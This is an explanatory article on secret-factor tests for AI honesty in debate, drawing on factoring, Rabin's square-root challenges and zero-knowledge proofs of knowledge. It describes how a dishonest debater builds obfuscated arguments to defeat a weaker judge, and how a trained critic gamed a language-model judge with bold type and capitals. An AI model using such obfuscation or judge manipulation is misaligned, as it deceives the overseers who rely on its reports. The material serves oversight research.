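# Secret-factor tests of honesty in AI debate

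## What the test is for, and why factoring is the standard example

A secret-factor test checks whether an AI system that claims to know the answer to a hard question really does, when the judge can neither work out the answer nor look it up. In the standard case, the question is about a very large whole number N, which someone made by multiplying two primes, p and q, and then published while keeping the primes secret. The system makes a claim about those factors, such as that the smaller one is below a certain bound or that N has no factor in some range. A system that knows p and q can make exactly the same claim as one that is guessing, so the judge needs some other way to tell them apart.

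People who work on AI safety care about this because they expect to depend on systems whose answers they cannot check. *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's 2020 account of experiments with human debaters, describes their ultimate goal as a mechanism for learning anything a machine learning model knows. If a model recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences, it should also tell its supervisors what those consequences are. Barnes and Christiano argue that when supervisors have no independent source of truth, any system of rewards is likely to favour the answer that sounds plausible to them over the answer the model believes.

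### Debate before a weaker judge

One proposed remedy is debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes as a game. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each system to win as often as it can. The systems choose their own answers, so both may give the same one. After training, users can take the opening answer without running the debate.

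The hope rests on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They did not claim to have proved this for human judges, and they thought it should be tested by experiment in each setting. One of their examples, counting primes, shows why someone might believe it. In a small version, the question is how many primes there are below 100, and the judge cannot count them but can add and can check a single number. Alice says 26 (the truth is 25). Asked to split her count, she says 15 are below 50 and 11 are from 50 up. Bob disputes the second count. Alice splits it into 6 below 75 and 5 from 75 up, Bob disputes the 5, and after a few more rounds Alice is left defending the claim that 91 is prime. The judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13, and declares Bob the winner. With an upper limit hundreds of digits long, the range is astronomically large, but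 the number of rounds grows only in proportion to the number of digits.

For this to work, Bob has to know which half is wrong. In their 2018 analysis, Irving and colleagues assumed that debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob would know. They proved that, under this assumption, a judge restricted to fast computations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. If Bob's computing power is limited, he may be certain that Alice's total is wrong but have no idea where the error is.

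Irving and colleagues also wanted to test debate at a time when few systems were better than people at anything worth debating. Instead of debaters who think better than the judge, they used debaters who know more, as a secret-factor test does. Two debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels they chose to reveal. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When one honest debater and one liar chose the pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the games. With four pixels the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. In these games the liar had to name a digit in advance. When it did not have to, the honest side won only 74.4% of the games with six pixels and 59.7% with four. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the public summary of the work, suggests that the honest side has an advantage because an image probably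 contains more pixels that convincingly demonstrate the truth than pixels that convincingly demonstrate a lie.

More recent work with language models supports the hope under some conditions. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe experiments at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics, with a language model as judge. When a single model trained on the judge's verdicts alone, its rewards kept rising while its true accuracy peaked early and then fell. Adding an opponent that criticised each solution raised the peak, closing about 45% of the gap to the peak reached by training on the correct answers. But the critic also learned to influence the judge with bold type, capital letters and talk of irrefutable flaws, and in preliminary runs accuracy collapsed until the researchers limited the length of its visible output. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal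 (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate with consultancy, where one system argues to the judge unopposed, and found an improvement only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. The asymmetry between lying and refuting therefore seems real, but it depends on the judge being good enough to follow the refutation.

Factoring entered this line of work in 2020. Barnes and Christiano had found that a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, which both sides know is wrong somewhere, though neither can find the wrong step. They illustrated this by asking whether RSA-2048, a public 617-digit number, has any prime factors. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) then proved in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that an honest debater with limited computing power can beat a far more powerful liar, but the honest debater must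 write out the whole argument. The planted question dates from June 2024, when Brown-Cohen and Irving suggested in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* that the opponent make up a number whose factors it knows and ask a fresh copy of the debater about it. They described this as one approach they were exploring.

### Easy to multiply, hard to undo

The number 8633 is the product of the primes 89 and 97, which anyone can confirm on paper in a minute. Finding those factors from 8633 alone takes longer. Someone can try dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7, but the first twenty-three attempts fail because 89 is the twenty-fourth prime. The search never has to go past 92, because a composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which here is a little under 93.

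Twenty-four divisions are easy, but the work grows quickly. Every two digits added to N multiply the range of candidates by ten, while the multiplication that produced N gets only slightly longer. For a number the size of RSA-2048, with two prime factors of roughly equal length, trial division would have to try more than 10^300 candidates. Mathematicians have much better methods, but as Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for factoring on an ordinary ("classical") computer, meaning one whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the number's length. The security of the RSA cryptosystem relies on this. A large enough quantum computer could factor quickly, and nobody has proved that a fast classical method is impossible.

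Checking a proposed factor, by contrast, takes one division. If someone produces 89, the judge divides 8633 by it, finds no remainder, and has no need to trust the person who supplied it. A piece of information that makes a hard question easy to answer and check in this way is a witness. Complexity theorists use the name NP for the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a witness that a fast program can check, and "does N have a factor between a and b?" is such a question. (The answer "no" has a witness too: the complete list of prime factors, none of them in the range.)

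Factoring is unusual, and useful here, because a fast calculation can show that a number has factors without finding any. The simplest version uses Fermat's theorem that if N is an odd prime, then 2^(N − 1) leaves remainder 1 on division by N. For N = 8633, the number 2^8632 leaves remainder 7020, so 8633 cannot be prime. The calculation doesn't use the factors, 89 and 97. It also avoids numbers with thousands of digits by dividing by 8633 after each step and keeping only the remainder, and repeated squaring reduces the work to thirteen squarings and five doublings. Some composite numbers pass Fermat's check, but the standard refinement, the Miller–Rabin test, detects them with overwhelming probability by trying several randomly chosen numbers in place of 2. A "composite" result from Miller–Rabin is always correct. A computer can run the test on a 617-digit number in well under a second.

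A debater can therefore be fully justified in saying that N has a factor without being able to say anything useful about where it is. In the small case, a debater who has only the remainder 7020 can be sure that some prime factor lies between 2 and 92, but has no idea whether it is below or above 46. A dishonest opponent can exploit this by taking one range at a time and denying that it contains a factor.

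Factoring suits the test better than other secrets because the public number N already fixes the answer, and a debater can prove the point by disclosing a factor. By contrast, Irving and colleagues remark that two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. The judge would have two assertions and no way to check them. Because multiplication is easy, a tester can also produce as many new numbers as needed and know the answer to each from the start. "Knowing" also has a fairly precise meaning here, which it rarely has elsewhere: the system holds the factors, can compute them with the resources it has, or can do neither.

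These advantages also make factoring an unusual case. Barnes and Christiano called their own example simplistic and did not expect it to cause real trouble for debate, because the two arguments look so different. One side offers a proof that a primality test works, while the other only asserts that long ranges of numbers contain no factor. A judge could learn to distrust arguments of the second type. They were more worried by physics problems, where they could not tell dishonest arguments from honest ones by their form. A physics dispute also does not usually have a witness that a layperson can check in one step. It therefore seems right to treat factoring as a clean test case, and to ask for a separate argument before applying a result about factors to a dispute about icebergs or trains.

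### Four states of knowledge and honesty

A system can withhold an answer it has or claim one it lacks. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* contains a formal model that helps to separate what a system has from what it says. Given a question, the debater's own ability returns yes, no or ⊥, which means "I don't know". The debater then chooses what to tell the judge, and it need not pass on what its ability returned. Comparing what the ability returned with what the debater says gives four states, set out here for the question of whether 8633 has a prime factor between 80 and 90.

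| State | What the system has | What it tells the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Knows and says so | The factor 89 | "Yes", and it can produce 89 on request |
| Knows and denies it | The factor 89 | "I don't know" |
| Does not know and admits it | No factor | "I don't know" |
| Does not know and bluffs | No factor | "Yes" or "No", stated as fact |

A system's state depends on the question, so the same system can be in different states about the same number. In the RSA-2048 example, the dishonest debater runs a primality test and learns that the number is composite, so it is lying when it then says that the number is prime. When it also says that a particular range contains no factor, it is bluffing, because it has no information about that range, although the claim will be true for almost every range it picks.

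The test is meant to distinguish a system that knows the answer and says so from one that bluffs. Both give a definite answer, which a tester who holds the factors can check. But if a system says "I don't know", the factors don't help the tester tell whether it is ignorant or hiding what it knows. This is a serious gap if the aim is to learn whatever a model knows, since supervisors would want to catch a model that sees a danger and denies seeing it.

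Some questions really are too hard to answer, so penalising every admission of ignorance would reward bluffing. Irving and colleagues wanted the judge to reward a debater for admitting ignorance only if it also argued successfully that the ignorance was justified. Otherwise, a debater could escape any question by claiming that nobody can know the answer. The researchers thought experimenters would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless, but might not notice if a debater failed to plead ignorance when it should have and its opponent had no way to win by pointing this out.

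One yes-or-no answer is weak evidence of whether a system knows the answer or is bluffing, because a system that guesses at random will be right about half the time.

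## Testing someone who claims to know the factors

Guessing is not useful when a question has a vast number of possible answers and only a handful are right. The simplest way to get such a question is to set aside claims about ranges and consider a party that just says it knows the factors of N. Tompa describes this situation in *Zero Knowledge Interactive Proofs of Knowledge*. An associate hands a colleague a 500-digit number N and says, "I know the prime factorization of N." The colleague can tell that N is composite but cannot factor it. Here the associate is the claimant and the colleague is the tester (cryptographers say "prover" and "verifier").

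### Ask for a factor

The tester can ask for a factor and check it by division. The factor must lie strictly between 1 and N, because anyone can name 1 and N as factors. If the claim is about the full prime factorisation, the tester should also test each factor for primality with the Miller–Rabin test, since someone might know that 1001 is 7 × 143 without knowing that 143 is 11 × 13.

A claimant must produce a factor to pass this test, so anyone who passes has one, however they got it. But each number works only once, because the test reveals its factors to the tester and to anyone who reads the exchange. Anyone who has seen the factors could pass a second test with the same N. This is a serious drawback in cryptography, where p and q often serve as a private key. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) describes a protocol by Manuel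 Blum for tossing a coin over the telephone, in which one party reveals the factors afterwards to show that the toss was fair. The two parties then need a new number for every toss.

### Ask for a square root

In the second test, the tester picks a random number r and sends the claimant only r² mod N, the remainder when r² is divided by N. The claimant must reply with a number whose square leaves the same remainder. With N = 77 and r = 10, the square is 100, so the challenge is 23. The four correct answers below 77 are 10, 67, 45 and 32. For instance, 45² is 2025, which is 26 × 77 + 23.

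There are four roots because 77 has two prime factors, 7 and 11. The challenge 23 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and the numbers below 7 whose squares also leave 2 are 3 and 4. It leaves 1 when divided by 11, and the corresponding numbers below 11 are 1 and 10. Either choice for 7 can be paired with either choice for 11, and by the Chinese remainder theorem each pair gives the remainders of exactly one number below 77.

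A claimant who holds the factors can therefore find a root modulo each prime and combine the two quickly, even when the primes are enormous. For a prime p that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, as 7 and 11 do, Rabin's *Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization* (1979) gives a simple formula for the root, which is the challenge raised to the power (p + 1)/4, modulo p. Here the roots are 2² = 4 modulo 7 and 1³ = 1 modulo 11, and the number that fits both is 67.

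Without the factors, nobody knows a practical way to take these roots, and Rabin proved that any such method would also factor N. His proof turns a program that answers the challenges into one that factors N. The factoring program picks a random r, computes the challenge, gives it to the answering program and receives a root s. The challenge is the same for all four roots, so s does not depend on which of them was picked as r. Half the time s is r or N − r, and the attempt fails. The other half of the time, the greatest common divisor of s − r and N, written gcd(s − r, N), is one of the two primes.

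This works because both squares leave the same remainder, so N divides s² − r², which equals (s − r)(s + r). N does not divide either bracket, since s is neither r nor N − r, so one of N's primes divides the first bracket and the other divides the second. Euclid's algorithm finds the common divisor quickly without factoring anything. For r = 10, the four possible answers work out as follows.

| Answer s | Remainder mod 7 | Remainder mod 11 | gcd(s − 10, 77) |
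|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 77, no use |
| 67 | 4 | 1 | 1, no use |
| 45 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 32 | 4 | 10 | 11 |

On average, two answered challenges are enough to factor N. Rabin also covered programs that answer only some of the challenges. If a program succeeds on one challenge in a thousand, about two thousand attempts will factor N. So a party that can answer even a small fraction of the challenges in reasonable time can also factor N in reasonable time. A random guess succeeds one time in fifteen when N = 77 (four of the sixty numbers below 77 that share no factor with 77 are roots), but the chance is negligible when N has 617 digits.

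The challenge is about the same N as the claim, and a theorem links the two. A tester who uses a planted question instead has to assume such a link, because that question is about a different number.

It also matters who chooses the challenge, as Feige, Fiat and Shamir (1988) show with a series of examples in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Identity*. If the claimant displays square roots of numbers that it says came from its own random number generator, the tester should not be convinced, because a bluffer can choose the roots first and square them. If the tester sends the random numbers and the claimant returns roots for a quarter of them, about the proportion that have roots, the tester should be convinced, even though those replies do not let it factor N. This is because the claimant could not distinguish this tester from one who secretly sent squares of known numbers, and who could have factored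 N from the replies.

In other examples, the tester first puts its random numbers through a public function, and the right verdict depends on the function. Squaring ruins the test, because the tester would send x and ask for a root of x², and anyone can answer x.

The square-root challenge leaks the factors for the same reason that it is convincing. Suppose the tester picks r = 10, sends its square modulo 77, which is 23, and receives the root 45. The tester subtracts 10 from 45 to get 35, and the greatest common divisor of 35 and 77 is the factor 7. After ten answered challenges, the chance that the tester still lacks a factor is less than one in a thousand. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the messages alone look harmless, since anyone can write down a number and its square. The tester learns a factor only by combining the reply with r, which it never sent.

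### Prove it without giving it away

Goldwasser and colleagues call a proof zero-knowledge if the tester learns nothing from it, beyond the truth of the claim, that it could not have computed efficiently alone. This must hold even for a tester who breaks the rules. The zero-knowledge test for factors uses a smaller proof, in which the claimant shows that it knows a square root of a number c without revealing the root. Take c = 23 modulo 77, and suppose the claimant knows the root 45. One round goes like this:

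1. The claimant picks a random number u and sends y = u² mod N. With u = 5, it sends 25.
2. The tester tosses a coin and asks either for a root of y or for a root of c × y.
3. The claimant replies with u in the first case and with 45 × u mod N in the second. Here the replies would be 5 and 71.
4. The tester squares the reply and checks it. The square of 5 is 25. The square of 71 leaves 36, and so does 23 × 25.

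A bluffer can prepare for either question but not for both. It can prepare for the first by picking u honestly, or for the second by choosing its reply in advance, say 2, and working backwards to y = 37, because 23 × 37 leaves a remainder of 4. But then it has no root of 37 to give if the tester asks for one. If it had both replies, it could divide the second by the first and get a root of c. A bluffer who cannot find a root of c therefore fails on at least one result of the coin toss, and survives a round with probability at most 1/2. The probability of surviving k rounds with fresh coin tosses is at most 2^(−k), which is below one in a million after twenty rounds.

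The tester learns nothing about the root because each reply is a random number. In the second case, the claimant has multiplied 45 by a random u, and the product is as random as u. The tester could forge the same record alone by guessing each coin toss in advance, preparing for that question as a bluffer would, and deleting the rounds where it guessed wrong. A bluffer in a live test cannot delete its failures. Because the record can be forged, a transcript of a passed test is not evidence to someone who doubts that the coin was fair or that it was tossed after the claimant sent y. A judge who only reads the exchange afterwards has to trust whoever ran the test on both points.

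To get from roots to factors, the claimant could take the challenge r² mod N from the second test and prove that it knows a root of it, without sending the root. Tompa explains why this still leaks a little. A dishonest tester may send a number that it did not make by squaring. If the claimant goes ahead with the proof, the tester learns that the number has a root, which it may have had no efficient way to find out. Tompa and Woll (1987), in *Random Self-Reducibility and Zero Knowledge Interactive Proofs of Possession of Information*, solved this by making the tester go first:

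1. The tester picks r and sends c = r² mod N.
2. The tester shows, using the square-root proof with the roles reversed, that c has a root. If it fails, the claimant stops.
3. The claimant uses the factors to compute a root of c.
4. The claimant proves that it knows a root of c, again without revealing it.

The second step needs enough rounds that a dishonest tester has almost no chance of passing. The step is zero-knowledge, so the claimant does not learn which of the four roots the tester holds, and Rabin's argument still applies.

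Tompa and Woll prove that a party that cannot factor N passes one run with probability at most 7/8, and k runs with probability at most (7/8)^k. It takes 104 runs to bring that bound below one in a million. The bound is loose because it allows for a party that can handle half of all challenges perfectly, and by Rabin's stronger theorem such a party could factor N. A real bluffer depends almost entirely on the coin toss in the fourth step, so its chance of passing k runs is very close to 2^(−k).

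Feige and colleagues make each round harder to bluff by giving the claimant several secret roots and letting the tester ask about a random selection of them. With five secrets, a bluffer survives a round one time in 32, so four rounds are about as strong as twenty rounds of the basic proof. They designed this scheme for smart cards, which have to prove their identity repeatedly without revealing the key.

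### What it means to know the factors

An ordinary proof shows that a statement is true. "N has prime factors" is true whoever says it, so the tester learns nothing about the claimant from a proof of it. As Feige and colleagues observe, the tester should accept a claimant who knows the factors and reject one who doesn't, even when the number is the same, so the definition has to refer to what the claimant knows. That is difficult because it is not obvious what it means for a machine to know something.

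Cryptographers settled on a definition of knowledge that grew out of a remark by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff. A machine knows a secret if an efficient program that controls the machine can output the secret. This program is called an extractor, and a test is a proof of knowledge if it has an extractor that works on any machine that passes.

For the square-root proof, the extractor lets the claimant send y = 25, asks for a root of y and receives 5. It then resets the claimant to just after it sent 25, asks the other question and receives 71. Dividing 71 by 5 modulo 77 gives 45, because 45 × 5 equals 71 modulo 77, and 45 is a root of 23. If the extractor made the challenge 23 from its own r = 10, the greatest common divisor of 45 − 10 and 77 gives it the factor 7. An ordinary tester gets only one of the two replies and cannot reset the claimant, so the test can convince it that the claimant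 knows the factors without revealing them.

The definition also has to cover claimants who pass only some of the time. In *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, Bellare and Goldreich (1992) criticised earlier definitions, including those of Tompa and Woll and of Feige and colleagues, for demanding too little when a claimant rarely succeeds. Their own definition uses a knowledge error κ, which is roughly the chance of passing without knowing anything. If a claimant passes with probability p greater than κ, the extractor must output the witness in at most n^c/(p − κ) expected steps, where n is the length of the question and c is a constant. The extractor may therefore take longer as p gets closer to κ.

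For one round of the square-root proof, the knowledge error κ is 1/2. A claimant that passes 75% of rounds must be able to answer both questions at least half the time, so the extractor needs about two attempts on average. At a 51% pass rate, the extractor may need fifty attempts, and at 50% it may never succeed. Repeating the round m times in sequence lowers the knowledge error to almost exactly κ^m.

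The definition of "knowing" here is broad and does not require the claimant to be aware of the secret. Feige and colleagues note that the secret might be in a part of the program that the claimant cannot reach, or emerge only when someone combines the results of many runs. This breadth seems an advantage for testing AI systems, since the tester does not have to decide whether a system believes anything.

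The formal model also fits language models well. Bellare and Goldreich treat a claimant as a function that takes the question and the conversation so far and returns a probability distribution over the next message, which is more or less what a language model is. Its operator can restart it from a chosen point and ask a different question, provided the operator also restores any hidden reasoning. One could therefore try extraction in practice, as well as use it in proofs.

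### Limits when the claimant is an AI system

All three tests catch a party that claims knowledge it lacks, but not one that has the factors and denies it. A party that knows the factors 7 and 11 can answer the challenge 23 with 24, which is wrong because its square leaves a remainder of 37 when divided by 77. An ignorant party might have sent the same answer. The extractor doesn't help either, because its guarantee applies only to claimants that pass more often than κ. Bellare and Goldreich intended this, and their definition covers only the knowledge that a party demonstrates in the interaction. That may be less than the party has, so denied knowledge needs separate treatment.

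A party that passes the test may still lie. A system might hold the factors 89 and 97, answer every square-root challenge modulo 8633, and still tell the judge that 8633 has no factor between 80 and 90. The test shows that the system can find the truth, but not that it reports it. A judge who has obtained the number 89 can settle the dispute by checking that it divides 8633.

For this reason, secrecy matters much less than extraction to a judge of AI. Feige and colleagues illustrate their aim with a mathematician who convinces a sceptic that he has settled Fermat's last theorem, an open problem in 1988, without revealing whether he found a proof or a counterexample. They admit that the example is technically inaccurate. The sceptic learns that the mathematician knows the answer, but learns no mathematics. That would be a poor outcome for a supervisor who wants to learn whatever a model knows,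 which was Barnes and Christiano's goal.

When the debater is willing to disclose a factor, the first test is the best of the three, and the leak in the second test is an advantage. A zero-knowledge test might still be worthwhile if the tester wants to reuse the number, or if revealing the secret to everyone who reads the debate would be dangerous.

Most questions also lack the algebra that these tests rely on. Tompa and Woll's construction works for random self-reducible problems, meaning that anyone can convert a given case into a random case of the same problem, then convert the random case's answer into an answer to the original. For square roots, one multiplies c by a random square. Checking whether two networks have the same structure is another example, since one can relabel the points at random.

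Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed that every statement in NP has a zero-knowledge proof if secure encryption exists. Under a similar assumption, Feige and colleagues gave a proof of knowledge for any secret that a fast program can check, by translating the problem into one about finding a route through a network. Proving knowledge of a secret therefore doesn't require special algebra, but these constructions still require a fast way to check the secret.

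The judge has no such check in a dispute over whether a new drug will damage some patients' livers. The judge could ask the system easier questions about the drug's chemistry, but there is no counterpart of Rabin's theorem to prove that a system able to answer those must also know whether the drug will cause the damage.

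## How a debater can bluff by splitting up a factoring question

A judge who cannot tell whether a drug will damage patients' livers may still be able to check a small part of the argument about it. Recursive debate relies on this. One debater splits a claim into subclaims that together imply it, and the other picks one to dispute. They repeat this with the disputed subclaim alone until they reach a point the judge can check, and whoever is right about that point wins the whole debate. Alice and Bob's dispute about the number of primes below 100 was a recursive debate that ended when the judge divided 91 by 7.

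### One path through a long argument

In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI system, here called Alice, that writes a large software change. Bob reviews it and says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice defends the function by tracing it step by step. Bob disputes a step that calls a library function. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that it describes a different version from the one in use. The judge looks up the version and decides the debate without reading the rest of the code.

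In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Barnes described the whole argument as a tree that the debaters have in their heads. The judge sees only one path down it, from the main claim to a single leaf. If Bob has searched the tree for a bad leaf and the leaf he chose is sound, the judge can conclude that the rest of the tree is sound too. This inference holds only if Bob would have found a bad leaf if there were one.

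Recursive debate can make the argument Alice has to write far shorter. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers an argument with t steps, each of which takes t more steps to justify in terms a person can judge, so the full version has t² steps. In a recursive debate, Alice writes out the t main steps, Bob picks one, Alice writes out the t steps behind it, Bob picks one of those, and the judge checks it. With t = 1,000, Alice writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. With four levels instead of two, she writes 4,000 instead of a trillion.

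### Denying the factors one range at a time

Bob's search can fail even when he is certain that Alice is wrong. In Barnes and Christiano's example, the question is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. Bob, the honest debater, runs a primality test, reports that the number is composite, and offers a proof that the test works. Alice picks a number X and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
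2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than X.

Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he doesn't know which. If he could reliably tell, he could factor the number by finding the half that contains a factor, cutting it in two and repeating about a thousand times. If he has to guess at each step, his chance of being right every time is roughly one in 10^308, so Alice will almost certainly finish the debate defending a true statement.

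Alice has to choose X carefully. Everyone knows the smaller factor is below the number's square root, so if X were above the square root, Bob would dispute the first claim and be right. Barnes and Christiano therefore specify an X that makes the two claims seem about equally likely to the debaters.

Brown-Cohen and Irving's version, in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, has more pieces. Alice cuts the numbers from 1 to N into t intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no prime factor of N. Since N has only two prime factors, at most two of her claims are false. If there are 100 intervals and Bob picks a claim at random, he has at most a 2% chance of picking a false one. The placement of the cuts matters here too. If Alice made 100 equal intervals for a number like RSA-2048, both factors would lie in the first one, and Bob would know it. She has to concentrate her cuts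 on the much smaller range where the factors could plausibly be.

Alice can then split the interval Bob picks, and keep splitting. Suppose she makes four subclaims in each round, and exactly one is false whenever the claim they support is false. If Bob picks at random, he stays on the false branch with probability 1/4 per round, so after five rounds he reaches the false leaf in one of 1,024 debates on average. Otherwise, the judge checks a true statement and declares Alice the winner. The judge could rerun the debate, but would need about 710 runs for an even chance of catching her, which is not much less work than checking all 1,024 leaves.

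The judge cannot simply take Bob's word that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest debater faced with a sound proof can also claim that some step must be wrong without being able to say which. Barnes and Christiano point out that the judge would see almost the same thing in both cases. Any step that the judge checks in the sound proof will be correct, and so will almost any step in Alice's argument.

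### Claiming an answer where there is none

Brown-Cohen and Irving describe the attack in general terms using two oracles, which are black boxes that answer a question in one step. H stands for human judgement, and D for whatever the debaters can answer, including by shortcuts they have learned. Given a question, each oracle returns 1 for yes, 0 for no, or ⊥ for "I don't know". In their model, H gives ⊥ wherever D does, so the judge never knows anything that the debaters don't. Debate is meant for the questions that D can answer and H can't. Brown-Cohen and Irving also assume that people could follow any answer from D if a debater broke it into enough small steps.

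Recursion would work if D had an answer to every question in Alice's argument, because Bob could compare her answers with his own and dispute one that differed. He cannot do this where D gives ⊥. The table shows what happens with 8633, if we imagine that it is too large for either debater to factor and that Alice splits the numbers up to its square root into four ranges.

| Question about 8633 | True answer | What D returns | What Alice tells the judge |
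|---|---|---|---|
| Is it composite? | Yes | 1 | No |
| Does it have a factor from 2 to 24? | No | ⊥ | No |
| Does it have a factor from 25 to 47? | No | ⊥ | No |
| Does it have a factor from 48 to 70? | No | ⊥ | No |
| Does it have a factor from 71 to 92? | Yes | ⊥ | No |

Bob would have to go through every range to be sure of catching Alice. In an argument with t such steps, this brings the total back to t² and removes the whole benefit of recursion.

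Three of Alice's four answers about ranges are true, but D gives ⊥ for all four questions. The judge rules only on whether the chosen range contains a factor, so Bob wins if he picks 71 to 92 and loses otherwise. If he could show that Alice doesn't know what she claims to know, he could win on any of the four. A planted question is meant to let him show this.

### Arguments that are harder to spot

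Barnes and Christiano were not worried about factoring itself, partly because Bob may be able to convince the judge that finding a mistake in the proof of a primality test is much easier than factoring. Alice should have found any mistake in the proof, so her failure to find one is evidence that the proof is sound. Bob's failure to find a factor is not evidence of anything, because nobody could have found one.

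They worried that the same trick works on questions where the judge has no such clue. They give a method in formal logic for defending any false statement S. Alice picks a statement B that neither debater can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false. She then makes two claims, "B implies S" and "if B implies S, then S". In logic, "B implies S" is false only when B is true and S is false, so if B is true, her first claim is false and her second is true. If B is false, it is the other way round. Exactly one claim is false, and Bob can't tell which without knowing whether B is true.

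If S had been true, both claims would have been true, so splitting a true claim this way never adds an error. Alice can keep splitting, with a new B each time. After ten rounds the argument has 1,024 leaves, one of which is false.

Alice looks for a subclaim that would support her answer, sounds like something an honest debater would say, and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. After enough of these subclaims, she is either defending something true or is allowed to assume many false claims, which she can easily use to argue for a false answer.

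Barnes and Christiano came to this problem through debates between people. In 2019, a team at OpenAI began using human debaters to stand in for AI systems, with judges who knew less about the subject. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues aimed for judges to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need a good grasp of physical concepts but little mathematics. One question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

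Unstructured debates did not work reliably, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and drew attention away from the weak parts of their arguments, so the team introduced recursion. In each round, both debaters made two to four claims within 250 characters and objected to each other's claims. The next round dealt with a single disputed objection. Dishonest debaters then exploited vague wording, for example by leaving it unclear whether "the iceberg" included the air inside it. To prevent this, the team added rules that imitate questioning a saved copy of the opponent.

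The team had more trouble with arguments that were too large for either debater to understand fully. In one debate, Barnes played both sides of a question about which of two pipes would squirt water further. She believed that without friction they must squirt equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she could use Bernoulli's principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster) to argue that one pipe would squirt further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't point to the flaw. The perpetual motion argument might have persuaded a judge, but Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to decide a debate on one very small claim rather than weigh two large arguments against each other.

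By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. Their published examples concern an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. In each, the early splits don't indicate which half contains the mistake, and Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it without looking at every claim.

Honest arguments can be just as unwieldy. Barnes and Christiano published two partial ones for comparison, and each had around 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in. The debaters' largest disagreement at the end of a branch was between a probability of about 100% and one of 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. The judges in these experiments were people who had passed a critical reasoning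 test and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

Barnes and Christiano considered having the judge reject arguments that don't match how the debater actually reached its belief. But this could also rule out honest arguments, because an honest expert may have relied on intuition or a shortcut that a layperson can't assess, and then has to build a different argument for the debate.

This is fairly good evidence that skilled people can build obfuscated arguments when they try, but weaker evidence about what AI systems would learn to do. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work, in which people played the game strategically and the team then changed the rules to favour honesty. The team also had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the stronger view that, because obfuscation emerged naturally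 in the human debates, debaters are likely to use it in some settings.

### Writing out the whole argument

Bob's difficulty disappears if Alice has to write out every step in a form that people can judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues built doubly-efficient debate, which they first released in 2023 and published at a conference in 2024, on this idea. It does away with recursion:

1. Alice writes out the whole argument.
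2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step alone. If it is correct, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob wins.

Suppose Alice claims that 8633 passes Fermat's check for primes. She has to write out all thirteen squarings and five doublings and end with a remainder of 1. If she does every step but the last correctly, she reaches 2419 and must claim that its square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8633. Bob repeats the calculation and points to that step. The judge does the division and finds a remainder of 7020. If Alice argues instead that no range contains a factor, she has to write out every trial division. She can do that for 8633, where the division by 89 would expose her, but not for a 617-digit number.

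The method is "doubly" efficient because both the honest debater and the judge need only modest computing power. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, which grows only slightly faster than T. The number of human judgements does not depend on T.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover questions on which people disagree. In their example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study because she estimates a 75% chance that a person would say it has a clear flaw. If Bob objects, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. The honest side wins such debates with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that probability.

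The number of human judgements stays small only if tiny errors in these estimates don't change the conclusion. For example, one changed answer barely affects an average over many people's answers, but it reverses whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even.

The drawback of this approach is that it makes the argument long. In the software example, Alice would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a significant sacrifice. It may be acceptable when the full argument is only a little longer than the debater's own reasoning. But an AI system may have learned from a vast amount of training data how to answer a question quickly, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* raises the possibility that an argument people can judge would be as long as all of that data.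 In that case, a guarantee that the honest debater needs only slightly more than T steps is useless in practice.

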